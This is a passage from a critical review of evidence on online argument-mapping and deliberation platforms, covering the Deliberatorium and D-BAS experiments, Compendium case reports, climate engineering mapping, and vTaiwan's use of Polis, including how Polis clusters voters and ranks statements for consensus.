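| Ease of use and collaboration, according to participants | Better | Worse |
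| Moderators' time during the discussion | 3 hours | 42 hours |

Of the 640 volunteers, 373 logged in at least once and 194 posted something. Klein, Spada and Paulson contrast this with a rule of thumb that only 1% of forum users start new posts. But the volunteers had signed up in advance for a discussion, so many of them were likely to join in. Only 95 answered the survey about ease of use and collaboration, and they may not have been typical of the rest.

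### Different accounts of the same data

The researchers published several reports on this experiment, with overlapping authors. In the earliest, *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, Klein, Spada and Calabretta said they believed the experiment was the first systematic comparison of large-scale argument mapping with a web forum. Later reports differ in emphasis but draw on the same discussions, so they are not independent confirmation.

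*Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms* (Spada, Klein and colleagues, 2014), presented at a workshop two years later, reported that the map changed how much people argued but did not significantly change how active they were or how many stayed. The journal article, *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018), is less favourable to the map. It found that the forum produced more activity and more ideas, and that forum users thought they had collaborated better. The map's advantages were that people argued less for their own ideas and looked at and rated more of each other's posts. Klein, Spada and Paulson also report the forum's advantages, but they stress how deep and respectful the discussion on the map was.

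Part of the disagreement is over what counts as activity. As many people completed the discussion on the map as on the forum, but forum users proposed almost four times as many ideas and logged in about a fifth more often. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in engagement, so chance could explain the gap, but engagement may still have differed. An experiment with 152 people on each platform has an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.32 and would often miss a smaller one.

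Even that calculation is generous, because people in the same discussion influence each other. One member can draw dozens of replies or drive others away. For results such as the number of ideas, the experiment effectively compared two forums with two maps. If the software made no difference, both forums would still produce more ideas than both maps one time in six by chance. With three groups on each platform, the equivalent figure would be one in twenty. The gap between 290 and 78 is probably real, because it is so large and because posting to a map takes more effort, but the smaller differences are less certain.

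The map's lead in arguments per idea may partly result from how the researchers counted. If ten people propose the same electoral law and each gives one reason, the map shows one idea with ten arguments, while the forum shows ten ideas with one argument each unless someone merges them. After the discussion, moderators spent 160 hours rearranging the forum posts into a map to compare the two platforms, but Klein, Spada and Paulson do not say whether they merged repeated ideas. The map also may not have had more arguments in total, because it had so few ideas that it would have needed 3.7 times as many arguments per idea to match the forum.

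It is also unclear whether arguing less for one's own ideas is an improvement. Klein, Spada and Paulson read it as a sign that participants were less preoccupied with their own views. But the Discourse Quality Index gives higher scores to people who justify their proposals, and someone who suggests an electoral law ought to say why. Forum users could give their reasons in the same post, but map users had to write a second post and wait again for approval, so some may not have bothered.

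Participants viewed and rated more of each other's posts, which is the better evidence that the map helped them engage with each other. To place a post on the map, they had to look at what others had written. It is also fairly clear that the extra work did not drive people away. Klein, Spada and Paulson also suggest that the map was equally valuable for participants, but this is hard to reconcile with the survey.

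The paper recommends a forum for collecting new ideas and a map for weighing ideas already proposed. This advice is sensible and fits the results, though no group in the experiment used one after the other.

### What the map cost, and what the party did

The map took about 17 minutes of moderators' time for each person who completed the discussion, compared with about one minute on the forum. At that rate, a consultation with 10,000 participants would need nearly 2,800 hours of moderation. The true figure might be lower, since most of the work in Italy came in the first week, while people were learning the rules. Participedia gives a higher total for the forum, 163 hours against 42 for the map, because it includes the time moderators spent turning the forum discussion into a map. That comparison is fair only for an organisation that wants a map at the end, since someone who only wanted to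 know what members thought could have read the forum in far less than 160 hours.

The final vote was not binding, and Participedia describes the effect on the party as unclear. Italy has since changed its electoral law, most recently in 2017, but neither Participedia nor Klein, Spada and Paulson attribute any of the change to the experiment. The party's leaders had mainly wanted to try a method of consultation, and Participedia reports that parties have made little use of the software or the referendum procedure.

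The experiment therefore used only one of the five measures of decision quality, the quality of discussion, and assessed it by counting posts and asking participants for their opinions. No panel of constitutional lawyers, for example, judged whether the map groups' proposals were better thought out than the forum groups'.

### Toxic posts

Klein, Spada and Paulson also found that posts on the Italian map were, on average, about half as toxic as those on the forum. But moderators had checked every post on the map before anyone else saw it, which could account for the difference.

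A later experiment removed this problem by having no moderators. For *The Medium is the Message*, Klein recruited more than 800 people through social media advertisements and assigned about half to a forum and the rest to the Deliberatorium. Both groups discussed the same eight newspaper articles, on subjects such as vaccine-hesitant parents and the conflict between India and Pakistan. Google's Perspective, a program that rates comments from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic), then scored all the posts.

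The average score was 0.19 for the 915 forum posts and 0.14 for the 812 map posts, an effect size of about 0.35. Posts that scored above 0.3 were twice as common on the forum. Most people were polite on both platforms, so the map mainly reduced the few unpleasant posts, but even a few can be enough to make other people leave.

Klein's explanation is that new posts on a forum quickly bury old ones, so people use extreme language to get noticed, and others respond with more extreme language. On a map, each point stays beside competing points, and a well-argued post is more likely to earn good ratings. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it against simpler explanations. One is that a website that asks for an answer or an argument gives people little opportunity to address each other, and therefore to insult each other.

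Perspective also measures wording better than intent. Klein found that it rated a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert" only 4 out of 100 for toxicity, but rated a sympathetic comment that repeated someone else's insult 76. If people on the map were sarcastic instead of rude, the program would have missed the sarcasm. The statistical test treated every post as independent. If toxicity spreads from post to post, as Klein theorizes, the result is less certain than the test implies.

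Klein's financial interest also calls for some caution, since he designed the Deliberatorium and owns shares in a company commercialising an earlier version of it. Even so, this is the best evidence that structure alone can make an online discussion more civil. It covers only one part of discussion quality, respect, and not how good the arguments were. The participants also had nothing to decide, so nobody was trying to win.

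### Arguing with earlier participants

Researchers at the University of Düsseldorf built D-BAS to keep the structure of an argument map without requiring people to learn to use one. Users have a conversation with the software, which shows them earlier participants' arguments, and they never need to look at the map.

A resident might begin by choosing the position that the council should put up 20 mph signs, and then give a reason. The program would reply with somebody else's objection, for example that signs are useless because drivers ignore them. The resident could respond in five ways:

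- deny that drivers ignore signs
- accept the objection and its conclusion
- agree that drivers ignore signs, but deny that this makes them useless
- accept the point, but say that there is a stronger reason in favour of signs
- say that the objection does not matter to them

The program prompts the user for a reason where one is needed, adds it to the map, and selects another argument. Later users see the new reason in their conversations.

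In May 2017 the university's computer science students used D-BAS to discuss how to improve their course, after student numbers had more than doubled in three years. Krauthoff, Meter and Mauve, in *Dialog-Based Online Argumentation*, report that 318 people visited the site and 47 logged in, which they had to do to contribute. Over almost three weeks, they added 255 statements, including 22 proposals. Most proposals attracted more than ten further statements.

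The students also moderated the discussion. Anyone could flag a statement as badly worded or a duplicate, and other users voted on what to do. The students corrected mistakes and merged all five duplicates. The researchers stepped in only three times, to split posts that made several points. The Italian map had needed ten trained moderators for the same kind of work.

The researchers examined every response that users had chosen and judged all of them appropriate. This is impressive because 137 of the responses were of the third kind, in which a person accepts a fact but denies that it supports the conclusion, and many people find that distinction difficult. But the participants were computer science students, who are unusually well prepared for it, as Krauthoff and colleagues acknowledge, and they all wanted much the same thing from their department. Residents who disagreed about speed humps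 might use the flags and votes against each other.

The paper's title calls this a field experiment, but everyone used D-BAS, so the study cannot show whether a forum would have done worse. The measure was again the quality of discussion, as judged by the people who had built the system. A survey found that users liked D-BAS, but no more than 26 people answered any question. The department had promised to consider the results carefully, so it would have been easy to check whether it used them, but Krauthoff and colleagues do not report what the department did.

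### A facilitator in the software

Another experiment from 2017 did include a comparison group. Participants discussed a political proposal on a website that arranged their posts in an argument tree, similar to the Deliberatorium's map. Some of them, chosen at random, also had an automated facilitator, a simple program that followed fixed rules. If someone gave an argument a low rating without explaining why, the program might ask for a reason. If an opponent had posted a strong objection, it might ask whether the person wanted to reconsider.

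The prompts led participants to interact more with each other but only partly improved what they learned about the issue, and the benefit depended on their psychological traits. By chance, the group with the facilitator had more strong supporters of the proposal and the other group had more strong opponents, which makes the comparison less reliable.

The experiment measured the quality of discussion by how participants interacted, and accuracy by what they knew. It tested the facilitator rather than the argument tree, but its result may help explain the Italian one. A prompt at the right moment can make people more likely to answer each other's arguments, which they don't automatically do just because the software displays the arguments side by side.

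### Deliberating together and alone

Online discussion takes time to organise, and people might get the same benefit by working through the issue on their own. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues tested this in 2017, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, with the help of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. The participants lived in the senators' states, and the subject was immigration reform. The senators did not join the discussions, but everyone knew the senators would receive a report.

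The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions and analysed the results for 402 of them. In the first condition, 198 people met online in 39 small groups, each with a moderator. The software took them through three approaches to immigration reform: a path to citizenship, border security, and rules for employers. Participants ranked six policies, discussed the pros and cons by text chat, and said whether they could accept each policy's drawbacks. In the second condition, 102 people went through the same steps alone, and the software stopped them from rushing. In the third, 102 people had the same information but could skip it.

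The researchers put all the survey answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how far each kind of deliberation raised the average compared with the group that could skip the information.

| Result | Group discussion | Deliberating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | +10 points | +4 points |
| Feeling that one's mind had changed | +9 points | +5 points |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | +9 points | +3 points |
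| Correct answers to factual questions | +4 points | +7 points |
| All nine outcomes together | +5.8 points | +3.3 points |

Discussion did better overall than solitary reflection, most clearly in how people felt about the experience. People who worked alone did slightly better on the factual questions, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Neither condition reliably made people less angry about immigration. The researchers found no sign that discussion was worse than solitary reflection for women, non-white participants, people without degrees or people who dislike conflict, but these groups were too small to rule out moderate differences.

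Discussion's advantage could come partly from the extra time it took. A group session lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while people in the other two conditions needed only 10 to 20 minutes. Group members also had to turn up at a fixed time, which probably put off the less interested. Minozzi and colleagues found differences between participants in the three conditions and adjusted for characteristics such as age, party and education, but could not adjust for every difference in enthusiasm. They conclude that discussion may well be worthwhile, but concede that its drawbacks could still outweigh its benefits.

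The factual questions measured accuracy, but satisfaction and enthusiasm are not among the five measures of decision quality. The experiment also had no group that chatted freely, so it cannot show whether the structure helped. The researchers also did not look for any effect on how the two senators voted.

### From discussion to decision

Together, the randomised experiments show that a website's design changes how people discuss politics on it. Requiring separate, labelled posts seems to reduce both abuse and the number of ideas, and prompting people to respond to each other makes them do so more often. These effects appeared among party members and ordinary volunteers as well as students. The evidence that people also learn more is weak.

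None of the experiments tested whether structured discussion leads to better decisions. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but they usually all advise the same party, department or senator on a single decision. To measure uptake, researchers would need to compare many separate decisions. For example, they could ask fifty councils to consult residents about speed limits and randomly choose which councils use an argument map. Measuring the outcomes of those decisions would take even longer.

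An easier test would be to have independent experts judge the quality of recommendations from several map groups and several forum groups, without telling them which kind of group wrote each one. The Italian experiment allowed an even simpler check, because participants on both platforms voted on the electoral law at the end. If the map had changed what people decided, the two sets of votes might have differed, but Klein, Spada and Paulson do not report them.

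## Case reports of argument mapping in public bodies and scientific advice

Since the 1990s, public bodies and companies have used mapping software in ongoing disputes about water, roads, gene technology and the climate. Reports of these cases rarely include a comparison group, but unlike the experiments, they can show whether anyone with authority acted differently afterwards. Applying Vrydagh's test requires knowing what the decision-makers wanted before they saw a map and what they did after seeing it. The reports seldom establish both, and most come from people who built the software or ran the meetings.

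### Two decades at a power company

Southern California Edison, a private electricity company, has one of the longest records of using mapping. Its environmental policy staff began in 1993 with a predecessor of Compendium, using maps to record the reasons for decisions and index the documents behind them. According to the Open University's *Increasing society’s capacity to tackle complex, socio-technical dilemmas*, they were still using maps this way about twenty years later. Edison had also hired a developer to make Compendium handle more data and work over an office network.

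That expense is better evidence than praise, because a company is unlikely to keep paying for a tool its staff find useless. But the maps may have been useful only as records. A record of reasons helps a company explain an old decision after the people who made it have left, even if they would have decided the same way without a map. The Open University, which led Compendium's development, names no decision that Edison changed because of a map. For 1993 to 2003, it relies on an account by Conklin, who designed a predecessor of the software and sells training in dialogue mapping.

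### A road reserve in Perth

The Stirling Alliance was planning a new city centre in the suburbs of Perth, Western Australia, and could not decide what to do about the Stephenson Reserve, apparently the land set aside for extending Stephenson Avenue. In 2010 and 2011 the consultancy Seven Sigma used dialogue mapping with Compendium to help it decide. The Alliance later said that mapping had helped resolve a long-standing issue after traditional methods had failed, and that it "significantly shortened the time frames to discuss multiple options".

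A decision followed. According to the WA Government, the city centre's structure plan covers the future use of the road reserve. The road came later, in two phases. The council built the first, according to the City of Stirling's *Stephenson Avenue Extension Project* (2022). Main Roads WA's *Stephenson Avenue Extension* describes finishing works in November 2026 on a further stretch with a freeway interchange.

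It is much harder to tell whether the maps affected any of this. The Alliance's statement omits what the options were, which one the planners preferred beforehand, and how long the discussion might otherwise have taken. A shorter discussion is welcome, but it does not show that the decision was better. The Open University cites the statement as evidence of Compendium's effect on public policy, but took it from Seven Sigma's own website.

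### The Delta Dialogues

The Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta supplies fresh water to about 25 million Californians. Farmers, cities, fishermen and environmental groups have fought over it for decades, often in court. The system depends on more than 1,000 miles of ageing levees, which a large flood or earthquake could break, letting in salt water. In 2012, the governor was proposing two 40-mile tunnels to carry river water under the Delta. That year the Delta Conservancy, a state agency, paid for six months of talks among 19 people from the opposing sides.

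Conklin helped design the talks. According to *Tackling a Wicked Problem* (2013), a consultant's case study, he persuaded the agency's team that it would be unethical to use planning methods meant for tame problems on a wicked one. A mapper recorded the conversation in front of the group as it happened. California Health Report's *A new conversation about water* (2013) describes a farmer and a levee engineer who found the talking frustrating at first. Both later said they had learned from it, and a representative of a powerful water district, which many other participants regarded as an enemy, said the group had "built some trust".

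The organisers wanted the Delta talks to build shared understanding, not to change decisions, and the talks changed none. The first phase ended once the participants had reached some shared understanding. The Open University nevertheless says that the mapping "led to breakthroughs in planning" the Delta.

One of the project's leaders, Kim (2013), gives the software much less credit, writing in *A Shining Example of Failure, Courage, and Learning* that the team's sophisticated tools contributed "only in small ways". Kim attributes most of the success to the team's effort to make people feel safe enough to talk. Participants spent nearly half of their time with the team visiting each other's farms, nature reserves and workplaces, and everyone began the talks by describing a favourite place in the Delta. People came to the first meetings because they knew and trusted the agency's director.

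Kim was involved in the parts credited here, so this testimony is not neutral either. It is still more persuasive than an endorsement, because Kim was also proud of the project and had helped choose the tools. A meeting in the second phase, which was supposed to look for solutions, also fits Kim's explanation. Conklin led it, but seven of the 17 people there were new, and it went badly. Kim had left by then and relied on the account of a journalist whom the project had hired to write whatever happened, including the failures. If the mapping had been the main factor, the newcomers should have made less difference, though one bad meeting can have many causes.

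*An Analysis of Key Indicators for Successful Collaboration to Address Bay-Delta Risk* (Van Skike, 2020) concludes that more than fifty years of planning and collaboration have made little or no progress against the threats to the Delta. That is hard to reconcile with a breakthrough in planning, though it would be unfair to blame the lack of progress on a six-month conversation.

### Why satisfied clients are weak evidence

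Suppose 100 councils deadlocked over speed limits each hire a dialogue mapper, and mapping makes no difference. If 40 of the disputes would have ended within a year anyway, because of an election, a new road budget or exhaustion, the mapper will have 40 clients whose deadlock ended soon after the maps appeared. Many of them will sincerely credit the maps, and the mapper can publish their most favourable letters, while the other 60 clients are unlikely to write.

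Clients also tend to call in a consultant when a dispute is at its worst, and from there it is more likely to improve than to get worse. The Stirling Alliance's remark that traditional methods had failed is consistent with mapping having helped, but also with the planners having turned to mapping at the low point of a quarrel that was going to end anyway.

The sources for the Compendium cases are also few and closely connected. Conklin developed the early software, wrote the account of Edison and worked on the Delta talks. Conklin's firm, CogNexus, supplied one of the endorsements that the Open University quotes. The university had collected more than 170 endorsements, about 1% of them from government. It submitted its case study to a national assessment that helps determine how much research money British universities receive.

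Claims can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. The Open University's summary says that a German journalist used Compendium to summarise "a medical ethics case to parliament". The same document later gives the subject as synthetic biology, and the journalist describes the occasion as "a Parliamentary evening event in Berlin". The journalist produced a map that experts on different sides accepted as a fair record of their arguments, but no law depended on it.

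Testimonials show that people outside a laboratory can use the software and that some like it. They are most informative when they are specific or when, like Kim's, they go against the witness's interest. They cannot show what would have happened without the maps, because the client usually does not know.

### Scientists and campaigners in New Zealand

A trial in New Zealand was evaluated more thoroughly. By the early 2000s the national debate over genetic engineering had become a predictable quarrel between "science" and "the community", and the Ministry of Research, Science and Technology paid for experiments with dialogue. *Issues Mapping* (Cronin, Midgley and Jackson, 2014) describes one of them. The diagrams used in it charted what people cared about and would accept, not how one claim supported another, so they were not argument maps. But they had a similar purpose, to let opponents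 see the whole dispute at once and find their own place in it.

The researchers interviewed 12 scientists and 12 members of community groups at length. Each person rated how acceptable various uses of genetic engineering were, from gene therapy for cystic fibrosis to adding a fish antifreeze gene to strawberries to make them keep longer. Each also placed eight cards, with labels such as "food safety" and "Māori culture and values", on a target of concentric circles, putting the issues they considered most central closest to the middle. The researchers combined the answers into charts that showed the two groups together and separately.

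Five people from each group then met for half a day with a facilitator. They used first names and did not have to say which group they came from. They discussed the charts, questioned each other in pairs without being allowed to argue back, and ate a meal together.

On the charts, 18 of the 24 interviewees had put the environment at the centre of the target, and it mattered equally to scientists and community members. Scientists were generally more willing to accept genetic engineering, but not all of them favoured it, and not all community members opposed it. The widest gap was over ethical and spiritual issues, which ten community members placed near the centre, while only two scientists considered them most central.

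All ten participants evaluated the workshop at the end, and seven returned a questionnaire two weeks later. Several said they now listened more carefully or made fewer assumptions about the other side, though one added, "my own views have not changed on the subject". The researchers concluded that the workshop had reduced conflict and uncovered agreement on some policy questions, such as the need to try other solutions before genetic engineering and to do more research on genes spreading between species. An independent panel reviewed all four projects in the ministry's programme, judged that dialogue reduces unproductive conflict, and recommended that the ministry use it in making policy.

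This is better evidence than the Compendium cases offer, because outsiders reviewed the programme and the researchers published lukewarm comments as well as favourable ones. But the participants were ten volunteers who had agreed to meet their opponents, and nobody ran a comparison workshop with the same facilitator and meal but no charts. The charts' most useful contribution may be correcting a false belief about one's opponents, but a short summary of the interviews might have done that just as well.

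No decision changed. Cronin and colleagues report that the ministry first wanted dialogue to inform national policy but, after commissioning the research, came to treat it as a way to improve scientists' communication skills. Meanwhile, the government had adopted a policy of "aggressively" promoting biotechnology. When Cronin later interviewed senior civil servants, they did not seem to notice that the dialogue was no longer connected to any decision. The researchers' next project therefore included a workshop for decision-makers at two organisations, to be held before either had invested too much in a technology to change course.

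### A map of the climate engineering debate

In 2010 the German research ministry commissioned six studies of climate engineering, meaning large-scale technical attempts to offset global warming by reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Gregor Betz and Sebastian Cacean of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology wrote the study on ethics. They collected arguments from scientific papers, policy statements, popular books and the press, and mapped them with the program Argunet. They then presented a draft at project workshops and revised it.

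The argument map in *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012) centres on the claim, labelled T1, that research into a given technology should begin immediately. The main case for T1 depends on three other claims.

- **T2:** It is desirable to have the technology ready for use at some future time.
- **T3:** The side effects of the research are negligible compared with the benefit of having the technology ready in time.
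- **T4:** There is no better alternative to starting the research now.

Other claims on the map conflict with these: that the research should be prohibited (T6), that using the technology would be morally wrong (T9), and that cutting emissions should take priority over climate engineering (T14).

Betz and Cacean used the map to test whether a position is coherent. Anyone who accepts a claim must also accept what follows from it and reject the direct objections to it. They can reject an argument by naming one premise as false, without proving that it is.

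Suppose the ministry wants to fund research into brightening clouds over the ocean by spraying particles into the lower atmosphere, so that the clouds reflect more sunlight. Its reason is that cloud brightening would be easier and more efficient than cutting emissions. The ministry has then accepted T1 to T4 and the arguments from ease and efficiency, and Betz and Cacean work out what else it must do.

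| What the ministry must reject | Why |
|---|---|
| A ban on the research (T6), and the direct arguments for one: for example, that it passes risks to future generations, or that the world has not given informed consent | A ban contradicts T1 |
| The claim that using the technology would be wrong (T9), and every argument for it, including the danger of rapid warming if the spraying ever stopped | It conflicts with T2 |
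| The objection that countries might use the technology as a weapon or fight over the world's thermostat | It attacks T2 |
| The argument that the research would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and the wider objection that the research has serious side effects | They attack T3 |
| The suggestion that the research could wait | It attacks T4 |
| The priority of cutting emissions (T14), and every argument for it, including the principle that polluters should pay | It conflicts with the argument from efficiency |

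The last row is the easiest to overlook. A minister could easily say in one speech that emissions cuts come first and in another that cloud brightening deserves funding because it is more efficient. According to the map, these two statements are incompatible.

The ministry could keep the research and escape the contradiction by dropping the argument from efficiency and saying instead that cloud brightening might one day be the lesser of two evils, so the world should be prepared. Betz and Cacean find that most arguments in the debate are compatible with putting emissions cuts first. For the same reason, a ministry that wanted to use machines to capture carbon dioxide from the air to meet an ambitious climate target could accept T14 or leave the question open. So the map can help officials choose both a policy and a justification they can defend consistently.

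It cannot show them which position is right. Betz and Cacean stress that many incompatible positions are coherent, and a coherent position can rest on a bad forecast. The map also showed that people on both sides listed side effects, some certain and others only possible, but nobody explained how to weigh them against each other. To maintain T3, the ministry would have to make that judgment itself.

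The map visibly affected the advice the ministry received. In *Mapping the climate engineering controversy*, Betz (2013) explains that the final assessment, which merged the six studies, begins with an overview of the map and a list of the most important arguments. The chapters on technology, society and governance then state which of those arguments their findings bear on. A reader can therefore trace a calculation of how fast temperatures would rise if spraying stopped to the moral objection for which it matters. Reports by several disciplines often leave readers to make such connections themselves.

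This is the clearest case in which a map altered a document written for a government, and readers can check this in the assessment itself. It is less certain that the map improved the document, because nobody tested whether officials understood it more fully than a version without the map. Betz, whose own method this is, found it very helpful for compiling such reports but describes no decision that the ministry changed. Betz also concedes that the effect on policy "clearly depends on whether the reports are actually read", and suggests talks, videos and interactive websites to make that more likely.

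### Maps of public consultations

A ministry has a reason to look at a map it commissions, but other researchers wanted maps to serve ordinary citizens. They built prototypes from real consultations, hoping to help citizens follow a policy and influence it.

*Computer Supported Argument Maps as a Policy Memory* (Renton and Macintosh, 2007) used Compendium to map the debate on Scotland's ban on smoking in public places. Its example was an imagined Edinburgh hotel owner who wants to warn parliament about the cost to the business, but first has to find the relevant debates, committee meetings and consultation results on several websites. The prototype put these on a timeline. For each debate, one map showed who said what, in order, without the heckling and rhetoric, and another arranged the same remarks by topic. A reader could work through a series of questions, such as whether second-hand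 smoke is dangerous, and see what politicians had said for and against at each step.

Renton and Macintosh thought the public needed this help because the government's consultation had produced confusing results. Of 53,474 respondents, 80% supported a law making enclosed public places smoke-free, but only 56% wanted it to have no exemptions. These answers may be consistent, since a person can support a ban and still want exceptions for some places. A map might have been more useful for showing which exceptions people wanted and why.

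The prototype could not have affected the law, because the researchers made the maps after the Scottish Parliament had passed it, by 97 votes to 17, in June 2005. They acknowledged that drawing maps by hand was slow and expensive, so maps of a live debate would lag behind it. They also worried that each map was one person's interpretation, although links to the official record would let readers check it. They had not yet tested the maps with the public. As a warning, they cited a planning dispute in Sweden in which decision-support software led to a well-reasoned conclusion that the participants refused to support.

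For a doctoral thesis, *Computer Supported Argument Visualisation*, Ohl (2008) studied the consultation on a draft regional plan for South-East Queensland, one of Australia's fastest-growing regions. The thesis examined how Compendium could represent what people had said about problems such as air pollution, water and transport. Ohl used interviews, questionnaires and government documents to develop a general model for designing consultation maps, and reports that commercial software companies have since adopted many of its specifications. Ohl does not list any change to the regional plan among the thesis's contributions.

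Macintosh later worked on the EU-funded IMPACT project, which developed argumentation tools for policy consultations. *PolicyCommons* (Benn and Macintosh, 2012) describes one such tool, which displays the arguments in consultation documents as maps that people can browse, with links to the original text. Benn and Macintosh were still working on much the same problems that the Scottish prototype had raised, including how to keep maps readable and handle large numbers of contributions. They discuss the tool's design and do not claim that it affected any policy.

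### A pandemic report in three weeks

In April 2020, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used SWARM, the Melbourne platform that did well in its developers' experiment with intelligence analysts, to compare ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions while the government was still deciding what to do. According to IARPA, they finished their report, *Roadmap to Recovery*, in three weeks and delivered it to the health minister and the chief medical officer at the end of the month.

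A hundred academics agreed on a long document within three weeks, which is difficult, and the platform probably helped. SWARM reports are in ordinary prose, so the minister did not have to learn to read an argument map. But the emergency also motivated the researchers, and they might have met the deadline with shared documents and a good editor instead.

IARPA, which paid for SWARM's development, cites the report as an example of the programme's value but does not mention anything the minister or the chief medical officer did as a result of receiving it. Officials were receiving advice from many other people that month, so even a close match between the report and later policy would be weak evidence that the report influenced it.

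## Taiwan's online consultations and the laws that followed

Most of the mapping projects produced documents for officials who had not promised to use them. Before the first consultation opened in Taiwan, a minister promised that the government would take part and respond. The process that followed, vTaiwan, is probably the best-known attempt to turn online discussion into law. Two of its consultations, on Uber and on online alcohol sales, are documented well enough to trace from participants' statements towards a legal text.

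### From a proposal to a draft law

In the spring of 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks over a trade agreement the government had negotiated with China behind closed doors. That December, Jaclyn Tsai, a government minister, attended a hackathon held by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists that had played a leading part in the protests. She asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy rationally, and g0v volunteers built vTaiwan. *CrowdLaw for Congress* (Noveck, Dinesh and colleagues, 2020) describes the four stages of its process.

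The first stage was the proposal. Anyone could suggest an issue at the volunteers' weekly meeting, but it went ahead only if the responsible ministry agreed to be accountable for it and a facilitator took charge. The volunteers then worked out whom the issue affected.

The opinion stage lasted at least a month. Organisers published background documents and a glossary, and used questionnaires to ask people what they knew and who else should be consulted. People could ask the ministry questions on a forum, and it had seven days to answer. They also voted on short statements in Polis. Afterwards the volunteers published the raw results and a written analysis.

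In the reflection stage, the ministry and the volunteers decided whether to collect more opinions or move on to a public meeting. They invited officials, companies, scholars and the most active online participants to the meeting, and broadcast it live. Viewers could comment in a chatroom, and the facilitator chose which comments to raise at the meeting.

In the last stage, ratification, the ministry had to respond to the "rough consensus". It could draft a bill for parliament or settle the matter with a guideline, a policy or a statement, which often explained point by point why the ministry would not legislate.

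The organisers did not follow this sequence rigidly. Some issues took three months and others more than a year. They skipped the reflection stage for a law that let financial technology companies experiment under looser rules, because there was pressure to pass it immediately.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is a wikisurvey in which participants can agree with, disagree with or pass on a statement, but cannot reply to it. Audrey Tang, a g0v activist who became Taiwan's digital minister, argues in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that this gives trolls much less reason to post.

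Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, who all worked for the organisations behind the software, explain what it does with the votes. It first puts them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Suppose four residents vote on the speed limit, and one of them never sees the statement about humps:

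| | Put up 20 mph signs | Build speed humps | Keep 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Resident 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Resident 3 | −1 | not seen | 1 |
| Resident 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Polis fills in the missing vote with the average of the other votes on that statement, which is 0.33 here. It therefore treats Resident 3 as a mild supporter of humps, even though Resident 4, who voted the same way on everything else, opposes them.

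A real table may have a hundred columns, so the next step reduces it to a flat map on which people who vote alike appear close together. Principal components analysis finds the combination of statements on which people differ most and makes it the first axis. The second axis is the combination that best accounts for the remaining differences. In the example, everyone who wants signs also rejects the 30 mph limit, so a single axis can represent both votes.

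People who have voted on only a few statements tend to land near the centre, because averages fill in for most of their votes. Polis therefore leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes and multiplies everyone else's distance from the centre by the square root of the number of statements divided by the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

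The software then divides the map into opinion groups. It picks a few central points, assigns everyone to the nearest, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats. It does this for two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and distinct groups. It never tries a single group, so it always divides the participants, even if their opinions form one smooth range.

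Finally, Polis scores each statement for agreement across the groups. For each group it estimates the probability that a member agrees, and it multiplies the estimates together:

Score = the product, over all groups, of (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

Suppose 400 residents split into a group of 300 and a group of 100, and everyone votes on two statements. In each group, 60% agree with statement A, that the council should measure traffic speeds before it decides. Statement B, that the council should put up 20 mph signs, has the support of 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one.

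Score for A = (181 / 302) × (61 / 102) = 0.358

Score for B = (271 / 302) × (21 / 102) = 0.185

A ranks higher than B, although 290 people (72.5%) support B and only 240 (60%) support A. B would need another 20 supporters in the small group to overtake A. Even unanimous support in the large group would not be enough. Tang explains that the score measures whether every group approves of a statement, not how many people do. Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square*, group it with the ranking method of Twitter's Birdwatch, which also relies on support from people with differing opinions.

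The score protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also gives the minority something close to a veto, whether or not its objection is good. It favours vague statements too, because each side can read what it likes into them. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score, but they can also let a statement rank highly when a group hasn't voted on it. If nobody in the small group had voted on B, Polis would put that group's agreement at one half, and B would score 0.449 and beat A. Anyone who relies on the ranking should check that every group has voted.

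Later versions of Polis also choose which statement to show next, favouring those that have support, help to place people on the map or are new. Other things being equal, a statement with no votes is about 81 times as likely to appear as one with many.

### Uber

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013. Its UberX service did not require drivers to hold a professional licence, and the head of a Taipei taxi association said it had cut taxi drivers' income by 30%. vTaiwan's poll asked whether UberX should have to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. Official voting began on 15 July 2015 and lasted a month.

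Published turnout figures vary a good deal. The table includes one from *The Join platform & vTaiwan*, a summary by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, and one from *Sorting a Public*, in which Moats and Tseng reconstructed the poll day by day from its voting records.

| Source | People | Statements | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noveck and colleagues | 925 | 145 | 31,115 |
| Moats and Tseng | 1,737 | 196 | 47,539 |
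| Small and colleagues, before filtering | Close to 2,000 | Nearly 200 | Not given |
| Small and colleagues, after filtering | 1,238 | 98 | Not given |
| Bertelsmann Stiftung | More than 4,500 | 145 | Not given |

Moats and Tseng probably give the most reliable figures, because they had the data. The highest figure may include people who took part in other ways.

The software identified four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second, and two on the third, one broadly for Uber and the other broadly against it. According to MIT Technology Review, each side then tried to win wider support by posting statements that everyone could accept, on matters such as passenger safety and liability insurance. Seven statements received almost universal approval, including proposals to set up a fair regulatory regime, register private passenger vehicles, and let drivers join more than one fleet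 or platform.

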